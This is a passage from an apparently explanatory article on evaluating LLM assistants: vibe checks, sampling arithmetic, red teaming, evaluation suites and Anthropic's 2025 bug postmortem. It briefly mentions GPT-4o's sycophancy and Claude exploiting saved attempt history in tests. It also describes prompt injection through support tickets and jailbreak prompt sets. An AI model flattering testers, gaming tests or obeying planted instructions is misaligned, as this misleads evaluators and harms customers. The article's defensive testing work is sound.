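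- New evaluation tools often take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

They conclude that human interpretation does things that scores often can't, and that researchers should help teams make it more systematic rather than try to replace it.

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap". One participant's team measured whether a chatbot's answers stuck to the retrieved documents. When the participant asked whether the team would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

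These reasons support human judgement more strongly than they support keeping it informal. If public benchmarks don't fit the product, the team can write and save its own test cases. The effort of learning new tools is an obstacle that better tools could remove. The lack of correct answers is a stronger reason for informal testing, because a team has to look at what the system produces before it can say what a good answer is. One participant described not knowing "what good looks like" before release.

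Impressions can be as hard to act on as scores. Another participant's team gave a training chatbot to a range of people, and a young Black woman found it "really patronizing", though its makers hadn't. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that although her comment was valid, the team couldn't tell from it whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

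The incident also shows how testers can differ from users. The team would not have found the fault by chatting with the bot themselves, no matter how long they spent. In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, the simulated developer and the simulated beginner had almost opposite preferences on the same prompts. The people who vibe-check a product before release are usually closer to the developer.

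Van der Maden and colleagues count variation between runs among the reasons for informal testing, but it also makes the results harder to trust. One participant's model worked "two times in five". Suppose a developer tries a request with those odds once before editing the prompt and once after. Even if the edit did nothing, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, and the developer will probably credit the edit. Running each request ten times before and after the edit would reduce the problem, but the developer would then have to keep the requests and count the successes, which is most of the work of building an evaluation suite.

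People also tend to try requests they expect to work. Some participants found it hard to imagine what users would ask, and tested only the "happy path", where everything goes as the designer intended. For example, the retailer's developer might try "Can I return a kettle?" but not a long complaint with two order numbers, one of them from another shop. A written test suite by the same developer will have the same gaps, but colleagues can see what is missing and add the complaint once a customer has sent it.

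A narrower claim survives these objections, which is that people need to explore a system by hand to discover what is worth measuring. Interviews about what people do can't settle whether they should also rely on exploration when deciding to release. *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* proposes a low-effort compromise. The developer keeps a small, representative set of inputs, perhaps a few dozen, and lists the properties a good output should have, without writing reference answers. The judgement is still subjective, but later tests use the same inputs.

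### The 2025 dispute over vibes and evals

In 2025, developers argued publicly over whether good teams needed evaluation suites, or "evals". Much of the argument was about coding agents, especially Claude Code.

In *Claude Code*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, the product's lead engineer, Boris Cherny, described how the team chose a method for finding relevant code. Early versions used an index prepared in advance. The team later let the model run as many ordinary text searches as it needed, which Cherny said beat everything else by a lot. Asked on what benchmark, he replied, "There's some internal benchmarks also, but mostly vibes." The team also chose text search because an index goes out of date as the code changes, and a company has to store it somewhere, which creates a security risk.

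Cherny was talking about one design decision, and he also mentioned benchmarks. Others made the stronger claim that Claude Code had no evals. According to Chaves in *Are evals dead?*, this was the critics' main example. *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, a Lenny's Newsletter podcast episode with two teachers of a course on evals, devoted a segment to the claim.

In *evals are a scam and were being gaslit*, a founder whose own startup had raised money to sell evals dismisses ready-made scores for relevancy, toxicity and correctness, and calls the companies selling evals "Merchants of Complexity". The founder writes that the "only evals that matter are the relationship between you and your user."

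Chaves, writing on the blog of a company that sells evaluation tools, treats the claim that ready-made evals are useless as the least controversial one the critics make. But his reply to them, that not everyone is building a coding agent, is a good one. People who build a coding agent can use it all day on their own work and can tell when the code is bad, while a team that builds an assistant for insurance claims has neither advantage.

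Ankur Goyal, who runs another company that sells evaluation tools, was less critical of vibe checks in the podcast episode *Evals are the new PRD*. He considers them "a form of eval", comparable to what a startup does by hand before it grows. The host had pointed out that some earlier guests relied on vibes alone to build features that helped their companies reach valuations of $500 million to $1 billion. Those guests are weak evidence, because podcasts seldom invite people for whom this approach failed.

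Almost everyone quoted here had a commercial interest in evals at some point, including the founder who turned against evals. They disagreed less than their language suggests. The critics wanted measurements specific to the product, and the course teachers told developers to read real transcripts by hand before writing any evals. They mainly disagreed about whether a team should then store its cases and rerun them after each change.

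By July 2026 the Claude Code team was turning user complaints into evals. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked whether they could be completely confident that an edit to the system prompt had improved the output. "We don't have complete confidence," said Cat Wu, who described a set of external evals, a larger internal set, and a growing collection that tests behaviour users dislike. Users had complained, for example, that Claude Code told them it was time to go to sleep, or stopped after two parts of a five-part task to ask whether to continue. The team ranks such complaints and writes evals for them in order of priority, so that it doesn't have to rediscover the same problems.

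This doesn't show how many evals the team had in 2025. It is also unclear how far other teams have moved toward evals. Steve (2026) judges in *Eval Theatre*, an August blog post, that serious products without an evaluation suite have become uncommon, but the evidence from public code is mixed.

### Which failures a vibe check catches

A vibe check is good at finding consistent errors on common requests if the tester knows the right answer. Anyone who asks the retailer's assistant about returns will see the outdated return period, but a tester who hasn't heard of the change will think the answer is fine. Vibe checks can also reveal problems that nobody thought to write a test for, such as a cold tone or a reply that is correct but tiring to read.

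Testing by hand almost always misses rare errors. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a tester who holds forty typical conversations has about a 0.4% chance of seeing it. Intermittent faults are almost as hard to catch. If a fault appears only when the order database fails, the database has to fail during testing, and the tester may still dismiss a single odd reply as a fluke. A tester who stops each conversation after three messages will also miss any fault that first appears in the fortieth message.

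Regressions are hard to catch by hand because the tester has to remember how the previous version behaved. Running the old and new versions side by side helps, but only for the requests the tester tries. A new version that is friendlier but no longer mentions the returns label may well make a better impression than the old one.

Sycophancy is an even worse problem, because the verdict depends on the tester's impression and flattery improves it. An alert tester may still sense that something is off, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Trying hostile inputs by hand can reveal crude weaknesses, but a tester who types only into the chat window won't see how the system handles an instruction planted in a support ticket.

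The developer is also unlikely to notice when a good answer is easy to misread. A developer who already knows how long card refunds take will read the assistant's explanation correctly, and would have to watch customers to learn that they stop reading at "instant".

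## Reading a sample of outputs, and searching for failures on purpose

A spot check can give a rough estimate of how often the assistant fails with real customers if the reader picks conversations at random and counts the bad ones. A tester can't get that estimate from made-up requests. Before release there are no customers, so the team has to sample from a trial or from requests it expects people to make.

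A red team instead tries anything that might make the assistant pay a refund it shouldn't, and one success is enough to show that someone can make the system fail. Sampling, by contrast, estimates how often the system fails. A team that confuses the two methods may take a sample with no failures as proof that nobody can break its product, or mistake a red team's success rate for the share of customers who will have trouble.

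### What fifty outputs can show

Suppose a share *p* of outputs is faulty and the outputs are independent. The chance that *n* outputs are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of outputs are faulty, someone who reads fifty has only about a 40% chance of seeing a fault.

| Conversations with the fault | Number a month at the retailer | Chance that 50 conversations include one | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
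|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5,000 | 92% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 39.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 29,956 |

The top row could represent the outdated return period, and the bottom row the wrong refund on a discounted bundle. At two minutes per conversation, reading 299 conversations takes about ten hours, and reading 29,956 takes about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a working year.

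If all fifty conversations are fine, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a sample of fifty would contain no failures one time in twenty, and the retailer would have 5,800 bad conversations a month. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of that limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper on medical statistics. One bad conversation in fifty is also hard to interpret, because the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%.

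Comparing two versions takes even more reading. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A team that reads fifty conversations after each edit to the system prompt will therefore detect only large regressions.

Clean results can still be good evidence about common faults. A run of 520 outputs with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps to distinguish those two rates.

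In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to forecast failures that may be too rare to appear in a test sample. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a particular bad behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. The highest probability they find rises predictably as they add queries, so they can extrapolate to the much larger number that a product will receive. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But a team has to choose the behaviour in advance, so the method won't find a fault that nobody has thought of.

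### When the arithmetic misleads

The formula assumes that the sample resembles the messages the product will receive. Fifty conversations from a quiet week in October may include few of the gift returns that arrive in January. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages, by a measure of shared vocabulary. Such prompts may be fine for testing resistance to attack, but finding no failures on them does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate among ordinary customers.

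Faults also come in clusters. The retailer learns less from reading ten replies in each of five conversations than from reading one reply in each of fifty, because an early misunderstanding can spoil every later reply. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of outputs in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With ten replies per conversation and a *ρ* of 0.1, the fifty replies give roughly as much information as 26 independent ones. Faults can also cluster in time. If the order database fails for an hour on Thursday, a sample taken only from Tuesday's conversations will miss the resulting errors.

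Clustering can make a published figure hard to interpret. When Anthropic tested Claude 2, it generated five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that nobody can calculate from this figure what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

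The arithmetic also assumes that the reader recognises every fault. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that this depends on what the reader knows. While labelling model responses, they noticed that someone who can program can judge whether code would work but may accept a made-up claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. If a reader spots only one wrong answer in five, they will notice a 1% fault in only 0.2% of conversations, and the chance of noticing it at least once in fifty conversations falls from 40% to about 10%.

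### Choosing what to read and who reads it

A team can get more from the same amount of reading through stratified sampling, which means dividing the conversations into groups and sampling each one separately. Suppose the bundle error affects ten conversations a month, all among the 2,000 in which a customer paid partly by gift card. The error rate within that group is 0.5%, so a sample of fifty has a 22% chance of including an error, compared with 0.5% for fifty drawn from all traffic. If the team narrows the group to the 200 that also involve a discounted bundle, the chance rises above 90%.

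To get an overall failure rate, the team has to weight each group by its share of traffic. If 4% of refund conversations fail and 1% of the others do, and refunds make up a tenth of traffic, the overall rate is 1.3%. Taking half the sample from refunds and forgetting the weights would give 2.5%. The team also has to guess which differences between conversations matter. Payment method, conversation length, language and the tools the assistant used are reasonable guesses, but grouping by them won't make it easier to find a fault that depends on something else.

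Experts can catch errors that ordinary readers don't recognise. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe several operations in which Microsoft's AI red team needed specialists to assess content that neither its own members nor a model could judge. They consider model graders less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. At the retailer, a consumer lawyer could read fifty refused refunds while other staff check simple delivery questions. Both should have the payment records beside the replies, to check that promised refunds went through.

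Experts have limited time, so it helps to write down what they look for. Microsoft's team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines will include examples of acceptable and risky behaviour so that other testers can recognise both.

An expert may still misjudge how users will react. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming. One was an engineer who worked on a therapy chatbot. Psychologists had advised the engineer's team, and their assessment questionnaires were sound. But users often found the questionnaires confusing or annoying when a chatbot sent them, so the team had to shorten them.

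### Three faults that Anthropic's checks missed

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its replies worse, and Anthropic's usual checks did not catch them. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* lists those checks as benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance checks, spot checks by engineers, and an initial release to a small group of users.

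The first was a routing error. Anthropic's system began sending some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that the company was preparing to handle up to a million tokens (pieces of text) at once. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made this much more common. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad replies while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

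The second bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or a program might have an obvious syntax error.

The third affected how the software chose each token. The software first found the most probable candidates, using an approximate method to save time, and then drew one at random. A fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates, but only for some models and batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could change when engineers turned on their debugging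 tools.

| Bug | Share of traffic | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | August 5 | September 4 | 30 days |
| Unlikely text given a high probability | Not published | August 25 | August 28 for Opus 4 and 4.1; September 2 for Sonnet 4 | 3 and 8 days |
| Wrong candidates for the next token | Not published | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5; September 12 for Opus 3 | About 10 and 18 days |

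The durations run until the first fix, and the routing fix took until September 16 to reach all of Anthropic's own services. The company didn't publish when it detected each bug. Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month, when the routing error had been active for about three weeks. It dealt with part of the problem faster, withdrawing a software update after Opus 4.1 had been worse for 56.5 hours, according to a notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The dates match the second bug, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 for several more days. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs.

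Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so they often couldn't examine the bad replies. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

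Spot checks probably had little chance of catching the routing error early. When it affected 0.8% of requests, fifty random Sonnet 4 replies had a 33% chance of including a misrouted one. The reader would then have had to recognise that this reply was worse than Claude's usual mistakes. If Sonnet 4 normally got 5% of requests wrong and the bug raised this to 5.8%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 10,000 replies from before the bug appeared and another 10,000 from after. Sorting replies by server would have made the problem much easier to see, but someone would first have had to suspect the servers.

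Reading more outputs may not be the best remedy, since two of the bugs involved code that programmers can check with ordinary tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests" (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code). A test could check that short requests go to the right servers, or compare the approximate list of candidates with the exact one for many batch sizes. Hearn was judging from the postmortem alone, and Anthropic may have had tests that it didn't mention. The company switched to the exact method for finding candidates and promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live service.

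The changes did not prevent the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. After its own staff and evaluations failed to reproduce the faults, Anthropic again traced them with the help of user reports.

### Why a hostile user defeats random sampling

Anthropic's bugs affected people who were using Claude normally, so a large enough random sample would have included some bad replies. But an attack may not appear in a sample of any size. If nobody has yet put a false note about an agreed refund in a support ticket, the retailer's past conversations contain no examples, and the measured failure rate is zero. Once somebody discovers the trick and tells others, it may work nearly every time.

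People share the failures they discover. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of hostile prompts. One interviewee became interested after seeing Reddit users post conversations in which ChatGPT had answered questions about robbery in detail.

An attacker can also keep trying. By the same formula as before, someone whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 tries. A real attacker may need fewer, because they can learn from each failure what to try next. To find weaknesses before an attacker does, the team has to search the same way, trying repeatedly and adjusting after each failure.

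### How product teams run red teaming

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm a product could cause and working backwards. The possible harms depend on what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model might help one person write a story and summarise another's medical records, and a failure in the second case is likely to be more serious. The retailer's red team might start with two outcomes, a refund to the wrong person and the disclosure of a customer's address. It would then list every way outside text reaches the model, such as chat messages, tickets and tool results, and test each one.

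Microsoft's testers test the whole application because attackers can exploit any part of it. In a video-processing product, they found that an outdated component of ordinary software could give an attacker access to internal systems, which a test of the model alone would have missed. They also found that simple attacks written by hand often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that real attackers are more likely to use them. The product's developers then fix the weaknesses the testers find. Microsoft repeated this cycle of attack and repair several times for its Phi-3 models. Repeating the cycle can also reveal whether a repair has caused a new problem.

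Red teamers also play ordinary users, and have held long conversations with a chatbot while pretending to be grieving or thinking about self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is probably worse when someone triggers it by accident than when someone gets it through a deliberate attack. The team uses software to vary prompts and score the replies, but people still decide what to look for and judge the difficult cases. The paper is Microsoft's account of its own work, and it doesn't report how many weaknesses the team missed.

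The people Ren and colleagues interviewed often worked under worse conditions. Eleven said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. One red teamer's boss had hinted by the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. Another red teamer's managers stopped the testing after the testers found that a weather-forecasting system had a basic flaw the defenders couldn't repair. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

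Some of the work was more like checking items on a list than searching for failures. An expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Few interviewees used research on real users to decide which harms to look for. Five of the 17 interviewees worked at universities, and the researchers recruited some participants through others, so the interviews show that these pressures exist but not how common they are.

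Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 tested only single messages. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so this is weak evidence of how companies test their products. The finding still matters to a small team that downloads a public set of hostile prompts, because the set may not include attacks that develop over several messages. Dai and colleagues found prompt-injection or similar tests in only eight of 157 open-source agent projects, so most lack even single-message tests of this kind.

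### Why a red team can't measure how often failures happen

If the red team can reproduce a failure, developers know that the system can fail in that way, however many clean outputs they have also seen. They still don't know how often customers will encounter the failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that after finding a prompt that produces a harmful reply, they may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another.

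Testers can estimate how often a prompt produces a failure by running it many times. Microsoft's testers looked for gender bias in an image generator with prompts such as one about a secretary talking to a boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, which gave them a rate for each prompt. How often users see the failure also depends on how many of them ask for something similar, which the team can learn only from real traffic.

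Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often compare these rates when they shouldn't. The paper likens this to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. One study may try each attack once, while another tries it many times and keeps the worst reply. If an attack works 1% of the time, its success rate is 1% by the first method and, with fifty tries, about 40% by the second.

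The rate also depends on what counts as a success. Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic scoring methods to the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models, 520 from each. The second model's reported success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the method. By one method, the first model was more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. By another, the second was more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because the method flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. A researcher who read all the responses found little difference between the models (4.2% for the first and 5.0% for the second), though this was one person's judgement.

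A red team that finds nothing also leaves the failure rate unknown. A tester who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one search rather than a hundred independent trials. Kaur argues that the value of an unsuccessful search depends on how often the same search would succeed against a flawed system and against a sound one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, finding nothing is nine times as likely with a sound system as with a flawed one. If they are 90% and 85%, it is only 1.5 times as likely.

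A team can measure the first figure. The retailer could give several testers, working separately, a copy of the assistant with a known weakness put back in. If most of them miss the weakness, their failure to find anything in the real assistant is weak evidence that it is safe.

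## Evaluation suites: fixed sets of scored test cases

Editing the system prompt can bring back a weakness that a red team found earlier or a bad reply that someone noticed while reading transcripts. Developers guard against this by storing such findings in an evaluation suite, as test cases they run again after each change. Each case has a request, the circumstances in which it arrives and a rule for scoring the result.

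A unit test usually replaces the model with a prewritten reply and normally gives the same result every time, so a single failure means something is broken. An evaluation suite runs the real model inside the real application and produces a pass rate, which can change slightly even when nothing else has. A public benchmark also has stored cases and a scoring rule, but it uses general tasks that many models can attempt. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar's guide *AI Evals* illustrates the difference with an agent that cancels orders. The company needs to know whether the agent picks the right order and waits for the cancellation to succeed before confirming it, which a benchmark of science questions can't show.

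### Building a suite for the support assistant

The retailer's team should begin by reading transcripts, since it doesn't yet know which failures to test for. *AI Evals* suggests a varied pool of about 100. Someone who knows the customers should read at least 30 of them before letting a model point out likely problems, because its suggestions can bias the reader. The reader writes a plain note on what went wrong in each transcript, often recording only the first error because later ones tend to follow from it. A team without users can have a model write the requests, but those won't show how common a failure is in real use.

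The team then groups the notes and counts those in each group. Suppose 31 of the 100 conversations contain a failure: 12 give the old return period, 8 announce a refund that the payment system never made, 6 sound cold, and 5 have other problems. The team can fix the return period immediately by removing the old document. A test case for it is still worth writing, because someone could restore the document by accident and the check takes almost no effort.

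Four of the cases might look like this:

| Request | Circumstances | The case passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Return a working kettle | Bought 20 days ago; the policy allows 14 | The assistant declines and the payment record shows no refund |
| Refund a broken kettle | Delivered three days ago; cost £30 | The payment record shows one refund of £30 to the right card |
| Return one item from a discounted bundle | Customer paid partly by gift card | The refund equals the amount that the eligibility check authorised |
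| "Where is my refund?" | The payment system returns no record | The assistant doesn't claim that the money is on its way, and passes the customer to staff |

Anthropic's guide to evals recommends making each case clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. A criterion such as "handles the complaint well" would be too vague. The guide also recommends storing a known good solution with each case to prove that the case can be passed. Faulty cases can badly distort a score. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After corrections and a move to a less restrictive agent set-up, the model scored 95%.

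The suite also needs both cases where the assistant should act and cases where it should not. If the suite contains only refund requests that the assistant should refuse, an assistant that refuses every request gets full marks. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude chatbot, and wrote tests both for questions that needed a search and for questions the model could answer without one.

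Code can score most of the retailer's cases by checking the payment record. Checking the outcome is usually better than requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. The retailer would make an exception for its identity check, which has to come before any refund. Judging tone takes a person or a model grader, which makes its own errors.

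The two guides differ on how finely to score. *AI Evals* recommends pass or fail over marks from 1 to 5, because reviewers disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and the team needs more cases to detect a change on the finer scale. Anthropic recommends partial credit, so that an assistant that verifies the customer but fails to process the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately. The retailer can do both by scoring each step as pass or fail.

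Next the team sets a threshold for release. If 100 cases each succeed 99% of the time, they all pass in only 37% of runs. If the retailer required every case to pass, it would keep blocking good releases, and its developers would soon learn to ignore the result. *AI Evals* suggests separate pass rates for failures that should stop a release and failures the team can tolerate. The retailer could investigate every failed refund case, rerunning it several times to see how often it fails, and accept small changes in the tone score.

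From then on, the team runs the suite whenever it changes the prompt, the documents, a tool or the model. Each test should start from a fresh copy of the order database, or a refund issued in one test may affect the next. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. Once the assistant is live, the team adds a case for each new kind of failure it confirms.

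The guides also disagree about whether to write cases before building a feature. Anthropic recommends it, partly because the company builds some features hoping that a model due in a few months will make them work, and it can run a suite with a low pass rate on new models to see when one does. *AI Evals* generally advises against it, since nobody can predict how a language model will fail and the team may waste effort on problems that never occur. It makes an exception for rules known in advance, such as never mentioning competitors. The retailer's refund policy contains many such rules, so the retailer can write those cases on the first day and the rest after reading some transcripts. As Willison (2025) notes, Husain and Shankar teach a paid course on evals, so their advice to write fewer of them in advance goes somewhat against their own interest.

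### How five practitioners built theirs

In practice, teams often test less systematically. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners working on products such as banking chatbots and tools that summarise calls. Their test sets were often just lists of examples in a shared document. In one team, three developers together sent about 100 queries over an hour or two, and finalised the system prompt if the results looked good. Another interviewee could get human reviewers only about once a month, far less often than the prompt changed.

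Teams put more thought into the cases themselves. Some sorted them into easy, medium and hard so they would notice if a change broke something simple. Teams with public products included irrelevant questions because customers "try anything". Several suppliers had to test for subjects a particular client had forbidden.

Lee and Kahng then built a tool that helps a developer expand the test set while editing the prompt. They explain it with a banking chatbot that should answer only questions about finance:

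1. The tool generates a request that the current prompt may not settle, such as how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs.
2. The chatbot refuses, because the message mentions employment. The developer marks this as wrong and writes down why.
3. The tool generates three similar requests, and the developer labels them to see whether the reason holds more generally.
4. The tool proposes a new line for the prompt, which the developer can edit or reject.
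5. The new cases join the test set, and the tool runs the revised prompt on all of it.

Sixteen university students tried the tool on a different task, writing a policy for moderating online comments. Each spent up to ten minutes with the full tool and ten with a plain version, then labelled 20 comments that had not been used to tune the prompts. The researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions using the F1 score, which combines the share of bad comments the model caught with the share of its flags that were right. The average score, out of 1, was 0.69 with the full tool and 0.56 with the plain one.

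The plain version lacked both the generated cases and the suggested prompt edits, so the gain may have come from better wording as much as from better tests. In a simulation, the researchers replaced the students with fixed rules for judging comments and ran one round of revision. Accuracy on unseen comments rose from about 0.40 to 0.50 with the full process, but only to 0.43 without the written reason and the similar requests. This suggests that a team gains more from working out what kind of request went wrong than from fixing a single example.

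### How many cases a suite needs

Suppose an edit to the retailer's prompt lowers the true pass rate from 80% to 77%. If the cases resemble real traffic, that is 3,000 more failed conversations a month. By a common standard, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop (its power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version gets its own random set of cases, the number needed per version is:

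*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For pass rates of 80% and 77%, the formula gives about 2,940 cases per version.

A suite does better by giving both versions the same cases. Some requests are harder than others, and with shared cases that difficulty affects both versions alike. Only the cases where one version passes and the other fails carry information about the difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for this, which for pass-or-fail cases comes to:

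*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *d* is the share of cases on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 10%, the team needs about 865 cases. On average, the edit would then break 56 of them and fix 30.

| Fall in pass rate | Separate cases, per version | Shared cases | Disagreement assumed for shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 77% | 2,940 | 865 | 10% |
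| 80% to 70% | 290 | 150 | 20% |
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 50 | 30% |
| 80% to 50% | 36 | 27 | 40% |

The bottom row shows why Anthropic can reasonably tell new teams to start with 20 to 50 cases. Early changes to a product often have large effects, which a small suite will detect. Neither a suite of that size nor the suites of 100 or so cases that *AI Evals* describes as common will detect the 3% drop.

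The team can use McNemar's test to check whether the difference between two versions is statistically significant. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to compare prompts on the same 164 programming problems. If *b* is the number of cases that only the old version passes and *c* the number that only the new one passes, the team calculates (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the retailer's two versions disagree on ten of its 100 cases. A split of seven to three gives 1.6, which could easily be chance, while nine to one gives 6.4, which is significant.

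Kotawala applied the same reasoning to public leaderboards. Across 40 pairs of models, testing both models on the same cases typically cut the number of cases needed by a little more than half, but 11 of the 40 gaps were still too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. Three of five common calculators and formulas give the number of cases needed when each model is tested on a separate sample, and people may adjust that number incorrectly for shared cases. In Kotawala's example, this mistake gives 515 cases when the right number is 1,028.

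As in a spot check, twenty rewordings of the broken-kettle complaint provide far less information than twenty different complaints. When Kotawala accounted for similarity between questions on the same subject, the number of neighbouring pairs of models on one leaderboard that could not be reliably ranked rose from four to six out of nine.

### Running each case more than once

If the assistant handles a request correctly 90% of the time, it will do so eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Anthropic calls the chance that all *k* attempts succeed pass^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@*k*. For the same request, pass@8 is almost 100%. Pass@*k* may suit a tool that generates several drafts for an expert to choose from, but the retailer needs pass^*k* because eight customers with the same request get one attempt each.

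A team may not be able to tell from a single run of the suite whether the assistant always fails certain cases or occasionally fails any of them. If 90 of 100 cases always pass and ten always fail, the team has ten specific faults to fix. The pass rate is 90%, and 90 cases will pass in every one of eight runs. If the assistant is slightly unreliable at everything and passes each case 90% of the time, the pass rate is also about 90%, but only about 43 cases will pass in all eight runs.

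Running 30 cases eight times gives a good estimate of performance on those 30, but doesn't measure performance on the requests the team left out. Repeated runs are also expensive, since running 100 cases eight times means 800 conversations after every edit. *AI Evals* advises teams to weigh the cost of a test against how often it still finds failures and how serious a failure would be. A cheap check on whether the assistant saved a record correctly can run on every change. An expensive model-graded test that always passes might run every two weeks, or before each release if it looks for leaks of confidential information.

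### Prompt "improvements" that lowered the score

Developers often add generic advice to a prompt, such as a reminder to be clear and complete. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested whether such additions are safe, using three suites of 30 cases each. In the first, the model had to extract facts from a text as JSON, a strict data format. In the second, it had to answer questions about supplied documents with citations. The third tested whether it followed instructions about things like length and format.

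Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ran every case under five versions of the prompt. The table shows how many cases out of 30 passed all their checks, for two of the suites and four of the prompts.

| Model and task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" system prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
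| Llama 3, document questions | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, document questions | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |

With the generic rules, Qwen's score rose from 4 to 22 on extraction but fell from 26 to 9 on document questions. A developer who tested only extraction would have confidently released the change. Llama's score on document questions rose slightly with the same rules, so testing only Llama would not have revealed Qwen's drop either.

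The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be due to chance, whichever cases changed. Llama's fall from 19 to 16, which Commey counts among the declines, could easily be due to chance, even if the new prompt broke three cases and fixed none.

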